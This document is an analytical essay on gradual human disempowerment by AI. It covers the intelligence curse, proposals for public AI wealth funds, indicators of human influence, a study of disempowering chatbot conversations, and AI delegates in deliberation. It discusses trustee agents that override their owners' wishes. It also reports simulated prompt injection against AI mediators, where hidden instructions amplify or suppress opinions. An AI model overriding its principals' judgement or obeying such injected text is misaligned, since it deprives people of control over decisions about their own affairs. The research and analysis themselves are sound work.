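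The incrementalist can also object that a large step, such as banning AI from public administration, might be a large mistake, and that people would be taking it before they knew much about the problem. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, emphasizes this point most. It argues that a sudden AI takeover might leave no time to respond, but a gradual loss of influence gives people time to understand what is happening and respond much better than they could today, perhaps with help from AI. The post concludes that work on the problem can mostly wait.

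That conclusion faces the Collingridge dilemma. Waiting brings knowledge, but *h* may be falling in the meantime, so people who understand their situation perfectly in 2040 might have no way to change it. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related doubt about the 2025 paper's assumption that societies can still notice when institutions stop serving them and act on it. If that ability is already damaged, people may not recognise the problem even when it is well advanced.

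The reply about vetoes is stronger, though it doesn't explain how people would keep a veto once the office no longer needs them. Caseworkers with a veto would have to use it early, perhaps while the system was working well and they had no mistake to point to.

The two sides could probably agree on a better kind of review. Besides asking whether the last step was a mistake, the office would look at all the steps so far and ask whether the people affected could still refuse the next one. It would then stop cutting staff at, say, 500 caseworkers, even if the AI system made fewer errors than they did and a further cut would be easy to reverse. A reviewer concerned only with correcting mistakes would have no reason to stop there, so concern about disempowerment changes the recommendation here as well as the reason for it. The office would also give up savings every year to guard against disempowerment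 that might never happen.

### Would people let it happen?

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, presents gradual disempowerment in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* as a danger that remains even if AI systems never seek power. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the idea for a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

The fullest critique is *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) by Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jedlička objects that the feedback in "Gradual Disempowerment" only ever makes things worse, and that people adapt, get distracted or give in but hardly ever fight back. Jedlička calls this technological determinism and thinks it fits badly with history. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went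 on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The people whose jobs AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers.

Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be "global and permanent", as "Gradual Disempowerment" warns it could be. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently, and their institutions have different histories. Some countries might protect their workers while others do not. Fear of advanced AI could also provoke a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

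This is a fair criticism of the paper's tone, and it gives reasons to expect *h* to be higher than a pessimist would assume. But the examples are less reassuring than they look, because Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a strike puts pressure on an employer who needs the strikers. A studio that could make equally good films without screenwriters could wait for them to give up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that protest and revolution will also become less effective as governments automate their police and armies. Jedlička's case is therefore strongest for the next few years, while employers and governments still need most people.

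Different political systems might not protect people for long either, if competition rewards the countries that protect their people least. Jedlička's guess about this is the opposite of the one in "Gradual Disempowerment", and there is little evidence yet to decide between them.

Other critics see voting as a safeguard. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, accepts that AI could cause great inequality but notes that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It says that forms of disempowerment that redistribution cannot fix will require political safeguards.

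Voting might protect people who lose their jobs to AI better than it has protected disability claimants, who are a small minority. If AI put most adults out of work, the people harmed would be a majority of voters. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that elections could continue while politicians came to rely on AI systems for advice, for drafting laws and even for knowing what the law is. They add that a government with little need for its citizens would lose less by taking their rights away. Voting is therefore a much better safeguard if people use it before that happens, while the majority still has other kinds of leverage.

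At the Nesta meeting, a participant who had read the essay *AI as Normal Technology* questioned whether people would stop being needed. The participant pointed out that lorry drivers also talk to customers, sort out delivery problems and use their judgement when something unexpected happens. If most jobs are like this, people will stay involved and ordinary regulation may be enough. But this objection is about how soon AI can replace people, and it doesn't address what institutions would do afterwards.

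One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, writing on the forum LessWrong, thought it more likely that a few people would gain most of the power than that everyone would lose it. The difference matters little to the claimants, since *h* is just as low when a minister ignores them as when an AI system does, but it matters a great deal for the choice of remedy. Another commenter, under a post called *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, claimed that corrigibility, in one of its AI-safety senses, would solve the problem. But a perfectly corrigible system obeys whoever controls it, and the claimants don't control it.

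The most pessimistic follow-up, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), uses a mathematical model to work out when law could protect people from AI systems that compete with them for resources. In the model, the AI is restrained by its dependence on people and by what it would lose in a conflict with them. Institutions can protect people only while the sum of the two is greater than the share of resources that people need. Once the AI no longer depends on people, its potential loss from conflict must exceed that share by itself.

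In the model, an AI would take what people have if it gained by doing so, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even without such an AI. But the model's conclusion about enforcement applies in both cases. A binding law protects people only if whoever enforces it remains willing to protect them. The claimants' right to a human caseworker would depend on a court willing to uphold it, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems might one day make judicial decisions as well.

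## Proposals to give people ownership and bargaining power when their work is not needed

People whose work is no longer needed could keep some influence if they owned part of what replaced them. Drago and Laine (2025) make such ownership a large part of their proposals in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published three months after *Gradual Disempowerment*. Both works argue that governments and companies will have less reason to look after people whose work they can do without. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", economists' name for the poor record of many countries rich in oil or minerals.

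### What oil does to governments

The comparison depends on rentier-state theory, which the economist Hossein Mahdavy set out in 1970. A rent here is income from owning something rather than producing it. Mahdavy noticed that Iran's government relied largely on payments for oil, which few Iranians worked to produce, so it could spend freely without taxing the rest heavily. Later writers concluded that such a government has less need to answer to its citizens.

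Michael Ross tested this in 2001 with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income. But oil exporters differ from other countries in many ways, and some might have been dictatorships without any oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using data going back as far as 1800. In 2011 they reported that growing dependence on oil and minerals had not made countries more authoritarian, and that in some tests it was associated with more democracy.

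Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in a 2014 reply and found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980, but not before. They attribute the change to governments taking control of the oil industry in the 1970s, before which foreign companies had kept much of the profit. If they are right, oil did little harm to democracy until the state owned it, which is a reason to worry about proposals for a government to own half the AI industry.

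Countries that are already democratic seem to be safer. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known example. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden finds it hard to say how far countries with weaker institutions could copy Norway.

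Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine expect the curse to be taking hold when governments depend on AI companies as much as Norway depends on oil (about 30% of revenue), the Democratic Republic of the Congo on mining (about a third) or Saudi Arabia on oil (75%). But Norway and Congo have turned out very differently despite having almost the same figure. It measures how exposed a country is, and is a poor guide to how well its institutions will cope.

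Some dictators also share resource income with their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept control of the money.

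Eibl and Hertog think that rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine do not find this reassuring. A ruler who no longer fears revolt can cut welfare, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt much less of a threat. Omanis also got good clinics without gaining much say over their government, so for anyone who wants to preserve human leverage, Oman is a failure too, though a far more humane one.

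### Keeping people useful, then making them owners

Drago and Laine's programme has three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratise. They want to avert disasters partly because they expect governments to respond to a serious AI disaster by centralising control of the technology, and whoever held that control would also control most of the economy. They therefore oppose a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI for a global authority that could decide when companies may train large models. They would rather prevent disasters with defensive measures, such as using AI to rewrite insecure old software and checking who orders synthetic DNA.

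To diffuse AI, developers would first build tools that make workers more productive instead of agents that replace them. Cheap and open models would let small businesses run their own systems. Drago and Laine admit that this would not keep people competitive forever, but they think a few extra years would let many more people acquire skills, data and businesses of their own. Later, each person would have AI agents that are closely tailored to their judgement and local knowledge and earn money for them. The state would tax the owner's income rather than the agents' activities. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

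The first stage closely resembles Croy's advice about computers in schools, but Croy wanted systems that teachers could correct, while Drago and Laine want workers to have something to sell.

The second stage is more doubtful. If an agent earned money only because of what its owner knew, the owner would have bargaining power. But if the agent could earn just as much for anybody, the owner's income would depend entirely on a law that sent the money through a person. A government could change that law and tax the agent directly without losing anything.

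Drago and Laine want stronger institutions partly for this reason. They recommend reforming campaign finance and anti-corruption law, and making courts and legislatures fast enough to keep up with a government that uses AI. They also want governments to prepare for a time when many people produce little of economic value. A constitution could require the state to meet basic needs, or a public fund could own shares in highly automated companies and pay citizens a fixed percentage.

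### Public shares in AI companies

American politicians began debating such funds in 2026. On 18 June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create one. According to its official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would each make a one-time transfer of half their shares to a fund in the Treasury. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a list supplied by Congress and confirmed by the Senate, would vote those shares. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. Each year the fund would spend 5% of its value on cash payments to the public and support for services such as health care. The bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, according to Roll Call (2026).

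Senator Bernie Sanders's office says in a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the fund's annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. Cash payments of $1,000 would therefore use nearly all of the payout and leave very little for health care. To pay everyone $20,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would have to be worth about $136 trillion.

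The payout could also reduce the public's voting power. The fund would start with only shares, and companies that spend their income on growth often pay no dividends. Without dividends, the commissioners would have to sell a twentieth of the shares each year to raise the money. After *n* years the public would own 50 × 0.95ⁿ per cent of each company, or about 30 per cent after ten years and 18 per cent after twenty. Dividends would slow the decline, but the public might have to accept smaller payments to keep its votes.

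In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. According to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the diversified fund would invest both in businesses that make AI and in those that use it. Governments and AI companies would decide together how to pay for it. The paper also recommended higher taxes on capital gains and taxes on companies' AI earnings, according to The Decoder.

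Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill. By July the company had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, according to *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). The government already owned 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, which it obtained by converting grants into shares. But The Next Web pointed out that nobody had explained how a private AI company would legally transfer shares to the government.

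People can lose income from a public fund even when its assets are left alone, as happened in Alaska. In 1976 Alaskans amended their state constitution to save part of the state's oil revenue in a permanent fund, and the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982. The fund now holds over $89 billion and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to the summary of Sanders's bill. But in 2016, after oil revenue had fallen, the governor vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend. Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto because the constitution protects the fund's savings but leaves the dividend to the yearly budget.

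| Scheme | Who holds the assets | What people get | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | A Treasury fund, with seven commissioners voting its shares | About $1,000 a year at first | Congress, by changing the law |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | A fund that nobody has yet designed in detail | Possibly direct payments from its returns | Whoever writes the fund's rules |
| A 5% government stake in OpenAI | The federal government | Whatever the government passes on | An administration that keeps or sells the shares |
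| Taxes on AI earnings | Nobody, since the money goes into the budget | Whatever each budget provides | Congress, in any budget |
| Alaska's oil fund | The state | $1,000 in 2025 | The legislature or governor, by cutting the dividend |
| Drago and Laine's personal agents | Each person | Whatever the agents earn | Lawmakers who tax the agents directly |

Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes in companies overlook their civic benefits. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, warned that such stakes would lead to nationalisation, according to Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

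Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may be offering shares partly as insurance against regulation. Tom's Hardware noted that news of OpenAI's offer came days after Washington had delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money each time it delayed a model. The loss would be small with a 5% stake, but a government that owned half the shares and had promised yearly payments to every voter would have a strong reason to let a doubtful product through.

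### Moving the burden to the state

In all but one of the schemes in the table, people get the money through a government. These schemes therefore face the objection in *Gradual Disempowerment* that redistribution only moves the problem, because people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

Suppose a family earns £40,000 and pays £10,000 in tax. If it is angry with the government, it can join a strike or a tax revolt, and the government will notice if enough families do the same. Now suppose the parents have lost their jobs to AI and receive £30,000 a year from a national AI fund. The family has as much to spend as before, but it no longer has work or taxes to withhold, and the government could cut off its entire income. An official could threaten to delay payments to people who join a protest, and a cautious family might stay at home even if no one made that threat.

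Andersen and Ross's findings on oil strengthen this objection, since they date the harm to democracy from when governments began collecting the profits themselves. The objection is weaker against schemes that give shares directly to individuals, because officials cannot stop a payment that comes straight from a company. But people can sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies, and many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply. Drago and Laine cite Russia's rapid economic reforms as a case where a few oligarchs quickly took over the country's resources.

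If a scheme's designers let people sell their shares, poorer people will probably sell first. If they forbid sales and appoint someone to manage the shares, people will depend on that manager. A law that let individuals keep the income and votes but not sell the shares would largely avoid both problems, as long as lawmakers didn't weaken or repeal it.

Someone other than politicians could also choose the trustees. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to Drago and Laine, recommends citizens' assemblies and government by people drawn by lot. If such an assembly appointed the commissioners of Sanders's fund, it would control votes in every large American AI company, far more than any Danish panel ever controlled. Congress could abolish the assembly, but it would have to do so publicly, while 340 million people were expecting a payment from the fund.

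Alaska's dividend may have some political strength of its own. The governor could halve the payment, but every resident knew how much they had lost. A cut in research funding or legal aid is much harder for most people to see. Equal payments also give rich and poor the same reason to complain, whereas only a minority has a direct interest in disability benefits.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) suggests spending part of the money from taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors. A tax on automated claims systems could, for example, pay a benefits office to keep its caseworkers. Paying the same money out as a dividend would give each citizen a little extra income, but the office would no longer employ anyone who could refuse to carry out an unjust policy. People who fear losing leverage more than they fear poverty should therefore prefer the subsidy. The paper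 regards the tax as a stopgap either way.

### What protects pensioners

Retired people seem to show that a group can keep its bargaining power when its work is not needed. Many depend on the state for much of their income, yet politicians take great care not to offend them. British governments have promised since 2010 to raise the state pension each year by inflation, average earnings or 2.5%, whichever is highest. If pensioners can do this well without anyone needing their work, perhaps everyone could.

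Pensioners vote in large numbers, and workers also have reasons to support pensions. Without them, pensioners' children might have to support their parents, and most workers expect to grow old themselves, so lower pensions would leave them poorer in old age. Disability claimants also have a legal right to their benefits, but fewer voters expect to need those benefits, and governments find them easier to cut. The difference suggests that pensioners' security depends more on other people's interest in the system than on their legal rights.

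Their rights are also weaker than many of them probably think. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the United States Supreme Court decided that workers who pay into Social Security do not own their future benefits, and that Congress may change those benefits. Private savings are usually safer, but Argentina's government nationalised the country's private pension funds in 2008.

One advantage of shares over benefits is that powerful people own them too. A government that seized small shareholdings would alarm large investors, and the courts that protect a billionaire's shares can also protect a retired bus driver's. Sanders's bill makes some use of this by requiring companies to hand over each kind of share in proportion to how much of it exists, so they could not create a worthless kind for the public.

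But secure property may not bring lasting influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who held a very strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Citizens who own a fixed set of shares could likewise grow richer every year while newer companies, in which they own nothing, make the important decisions. Sanders's tax would at least apply to new companies once they were large enough. The paper also cites Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who raise the worse possibility that people could become too weak to defend their property.

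Rights and property could probably keep people comfortable for a long time in a country with independent courts, and perhaps for generations in a country like Norway. This protection would be less reliable once the workers who side with pensioners had lost their jobs too. Anyone who wants a public fund that pays residents should therefore set it up before then, and put the payments as well as the savings into the constitution. Alaska's constitution protects only the savings.

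### Who owns the gains

Technology assessors have said little about ownership. A Dutch workshop might have asked whether shoppers would accept a new food package, but not who should own the company that made it. Collingridge wanted affected groups to have a veto, which would give them power over a technology but no share of the profit. A public shareholding is therefore a different recommendation, not just the older advice applied sooner.

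Spreading ownership more widely is a familiar recommendation in political economy. In 1964 the British economist James Meade considered what would happen if automation greatly reduced the value of most people's work. He feared a society with a few extremely rich owners and a large class of poorly paid servants. He doubted that trade unions or the welfare state could prevent this by themselves, and recommended a "property-owning democracy", in which taxes on inheritance and other measures would spread wealth widely. In the 1980s he added that the state should own a large part of the country's shares, leave managing the companies to others, and use the income to pay every citizen a "social dividend".

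OpenAI's proposal is much closer than Sanders's to Meade's later plan, since Sanders wants the public to vote its shares. Meade shared the concern with leverage, and valued property for the bargaining strength and independence it gives its owner as well as for the income. The idea behind Drago and Laine's fund is therefore sixty years old, though it is new to technology assessment. Drago and Laine add an account of why governments might stop caring about people who own nothing, and a plan to steer the technology so that people stay useful for longer.

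Public ownership can also entrench AI, which Collingridge wanted to avoid. A technology becomes entrenched partly because people acquire an interest in keeping it, and a yearly dividend would give the whole population that interest. President Trump presented this as an advantage. According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), he said that if Americans benefit from the success of AI, "they're gonna like it better".

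The size of the effect depends on what people want to stop. If a company had to withdraw a dangerous product and lost $10 billion of its value, Sanders's fund would lose $5 billion, and its annual payments would fall by about 74 cents a person. But if Congress paused the development of advanced AI and the companies lost half their value, the payments would fall by more than $500 a person each year. Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", and his bill would give them the votes to do it, but also a good financial reason to vote against it.

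With a more diversified fund, like the one OpenAI proposed, voters would lose less money from a pause, but the same investment would buy them fewer shareholder votes in AI companies.

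## Measuring human influence and using AI delegates to speak for people

Most of the influence people have over institutions is harder to count than the shares a public fund owns. For example, nobody records the strikes that a ministry avoided by making concessions in time. This makes it difficult to tell whether people are losing influence, let alone to help them before it is too late. AI may help with both. Researchers can use it to search millions of conversations for signs of trouble, and people can send AI agents to speak for them in discussions they have no time to attend.

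### What the proposed indicators would miss

*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Economists would track AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and researchers would estimate what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make. They would also track how complicated legislation is, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers similar figures.

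AI's share of output is hard to measure. Brookings' *Counting AI*, a proposal for adding AI to American national statistics, points out that output was easier to measure when most of it was crops and manufactured goods. Business surveys usually ask whether a firm uses AI, but not how much it buys or what for. Even an accurate figure for spending on AI could mislead. Suppose a benefits office spends £25 million a year on caseworkers, then replaces them with an AI system that costs £5 million. Statisticians will record £5 million of AI, although it does all the work that used to cost £25 million, and they will underestimate its role even more as AI gets cheaper.

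The share of decisions made by people depends on who counts as the decision-maker. If a caseworker approves 300 AI recommendations a day, the office can truthfully report that a person decided every claim. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of AI's influence on culture. To exclude oversight like the caseworker's, it counts oversight as meaningful only if a person has the authority to overrule the system and records show that people do so at more than a minimum rate. But the right rate depends on how often the system is wrong. An office with an excellent system might fail this test because its staff rarely need to overrule it, and an office whose staff overruled the system at random could pass.

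A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, proposes a better test: slip in cases that the overseers ought to reject and see whether they do. One commenter replies that this would still miss institutional failures, such as when staff report an error but managers worried about liability do nothing.

Complexity is the weakest of the three indicators. Most people found tax law too complex to understand long before AI, and an AI system might make it easier to follow by explaining it. A short, clear law can also leave people with no influence, for example by letting the office's system decide every claim and barring appeals.

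The post's main complaint applies to most measures of AI use, which do not distinguish uses that give people more power from those that give them less. For example, programmers who have AI write all their code may simply be building more of what they want.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) look more directly at power. Their report for the research organisation RAND, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question whatever everyone else wants, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They would track how large the minimal coalitions are, who belongs to them, and how widely the power to decide is spread. They would also watch for an end state in which a single minimal coalition can settle everything.

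Suppose five people hear appeals against the benefits office and decide by majority. Any three of them can settle a case, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. If the office replaces two of the five with AI systems, people still hold most of the seats, but only one of the ten coalitions is entirely human. The three people can then outvote the two AI systems only if they all agree.

This improves on counting how much AI an office uses, but it works best where the rules specify who decides. Moon and Boudreaux warn that AI can also gain power by controlling which options reach human decision-makers. If an AI system chose which appeals the panel heard, the list of panel members would not change. The claimants are not on the panel either, and any influence they have comes from voters, courts and newspapers.

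Mathematical measures of power have not yet filled this gap. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures people's power by their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, but leaves out their ability to influence other people's power. Human leverage consists largely of that ability, as when workers strike and disrupt their employer's plans.

### What 1.5 million conversations reveal

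The best data so far are about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Under one definition, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or act against their own values. The definition comes with the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might not distort the facts but still pressure the person into caring less about them. Or it might draft a public comment that the person sends without noticing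 that it misstates their view.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are. The researchers therefore looked mainly for conversations that could have had these effects, and rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. An assistant that fails to correct a wrong statistic is a mild case, and one that confirms a delusion about a government plot is a severe case. A small model first filtered out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

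| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but an assistant holding 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those about software.

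Users had mostly asked for the answers Claude gave, such as whether they were in the wrong or what to write to a partner, and they usually accepted them. The researchers also found signs of actual harm, such as people who sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in about 5 conversations in 10,000, and signs of a regrettable action in about 2. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message may never tell Claude.

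The ratings are less exact than they look in the table. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level, except where a person had chosen "severe". Small errors matter because moderate cases greatly outnumber severe ones. If one in twenty of the moderate cases involving beliefs were really severe, the severe rate would be about a quarter higher.

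Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about cannot fully explain the increase. But people who rate conversations are not typical users. As models made fewer basic mistakes, users would have had fewer to complain about, so other kinds of conversation would have made up a larger share of the ratings even if they were no more common.

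The users' ratings are more worrying than the trend. People gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. They did so less often when they had acted on the advice and regretted it, but those who had acted on a false belief still tended to rate the conversation favorably. A company that trained its models only to please users in the moment could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, the kind used in training to predict which answers people will like, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged potentially disempowering answers.

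Outsiders can check little of this, because a few AI companies hold most of the data. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies, each of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude (Anthropic, 2026). A group at Stanford University found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, but also that they set the direction in nearly three-quarters and usually adapted what Claude produced. Counting only the delegation would have made it seem that people were giving up much more control than they were. Claude sorted the conversations and the groups saw only the resulting categories and percentages, and Anthropic acknowledges that errors are hard to catch this way.

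Even perfect ratings would not measure people's influence over institutions, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim that theirs do. For example, someone refused benefits might use Claude to understand the decision letter and write an appeal that says exactly what they mean. That conversation should be rated "none", but the benefits office could still ignore the appeal. The data also cover only the consumer version of Claude, so they would not include the office's own claims system.

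The definition also leaves out most lost skills. Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars disempowered, unless they need that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Caseworkers who had forgotten how to assess a claim might not count either. Collingridge would have wanted to know about their lost skill, because the office would need it to go back to its old methods.

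The two kinds of disempowerment may be connected. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people working with AI could produce work that does not reflect their values, and that this work could displace everyone else's because it is cheaper. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks which indicators would show individual dependence turning into a loss of influence over institutions, a question nobody has answered well yet.

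### From AI mediators to AI delegates

The second tool is meant to help people use their influence. AI researchers first tried AI as a mediator. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues published a large British experiment with a system called the Habermas Machine. Participants wrote their opinions on a question, the system drafted a statement for the group, and the participants criticised the draft so the system could improve it. They generally preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

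This kind of mediator can handle far more opinions than a person could, but participants still have to read, write and come back for the next round. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) therefore built a public website where AI agents take part on people's behalf. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes that the user can edit. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open discussions, joins those its notes seem to cover, and writes a short opinion. Agents can also propose a joint statement. Every agent ranks all the proposals, and the website compares them in pairs to find the one with the most support.

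The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from their notes began with the same phrase. Opinions written from notes had an average text similarity of 0.745, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.649 for those written after a fresh interview on the subject. Only 33 opinions were written after an interview, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. The agents seem to have written what a language model would say anyway. This would be a serious fault in an agent for a disability claimant, whose case may depend on unusual details.

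Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 ever changed one of their agent's opinions. Some of the others may have been satisfied. A correction affected only what the agent did next, so users had to find and change its earlier opinions one by one. This would take longer the more an agent did for its user.

Predicting a person's choices is a stricter test of how well an agent models the person it represents. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from volunteers who chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest better than a rule that assumes people always prefer their own side's policies. The models were much weaker than today's, so current ones could well do better.

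An average can hide large differences between people. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes agents that vote for shareholders, reviews research in which models predicted majority groups better than minorities, whom they sometimes caricatured. Giving the models information about the particular person reduced the problem. Claimants would therefore probably need long interviews more than most people.

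Most of these tests count an agent as good if it says what its owner would have said. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) instead considers an agent that acts in its owner's long-term interests, even against the owner's wishes. If the office offered a claimant a small payment to drop an appeal, a delegate might accept because the claimant needs money this week, while a trustee might refuse because the appeal was likely to succeed. The trustee might get the claimant more money, but it would replace the claimant's judgement with its own, which Sharma and colleagues regard as a risk of disempowerment even when the intention is good.

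### Unequal agents

An agent can represent someone faithfully and still argue badly for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which agents for simulated people divided a budget among four priorities. They measured each person's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one that person wanted. They added up the differences between the two budgets, halved the total and subtracted it from 100. For example, if someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 25 for each, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the score would be 80.

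People had more influence if they told their agents to write at length, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later, or if they ran on Claude rather than on any of four rival models. None of these advantages depends on whether a person's view is reasonable. Organisers could remove some of them by changing the speaking order or giving everyone the same model, but people would still write different instructions.

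The researchers, at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, then tried the method on 746 real people. Most preferred to take part themselves. They rated being represented by an agent below that, but above giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. However, the other four speakers in the direct discussions were AI agents simulating people, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people would feel if a neighbour's agent outargued theirs.

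People may not notice when a weaker AI model represents them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on a median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

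Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference in this market, but uncooperative agents did better in the budget discussions. Either way, a claimant with a cheap agent would be at a disadvantage to a ministry with an expensive one, and would probably think the process had been fair.

### Depending on the tools

One objection to AI delegates is that they give people more AI systems to depend on. If a claimants' association replaces its human advisers with cheaper agents, it can no longer tell whether the agents argue well, and it will find them expensive to give up. The agents may also come from the company that supplies the office's claims system. People may overlook these dangers because they tend to like conversations that could disempower them, and they seldom correct their agents. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) suggests that helping to design an agent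 may also lead people to trust it too much.

Agents and AI mediators also give opponents something new to attack. Gudiño-Rosero simulated people who hid instructions to the AI in their contributions to a discussion to amplify some opinions or suppress others. How well this worked depended on the balance of opinion and the attackers' rhetoric. Models became harder to manipulate when they were trained to reason about the contributions.

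The argument for delegates is that people cannot keep up without them. If the benefits office revised its rules every week and published 200 pages of reasons each time, a claimant who read 30 pages an hour would need almost seven hours a week to follow the changes. A consensus conference, which needs two weekends of preparation, would come too late. The office and its suppliers would use AI whether or not the claimants did.

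The argument that people need AI to keep up depends on whether the pace is necessary. It is strong in a market where a slower firm loses its customers, but weaker for a benefits office, which has no competitors. Parliament could require the office to change its rules no more than twice a year and explain them in ten pages.

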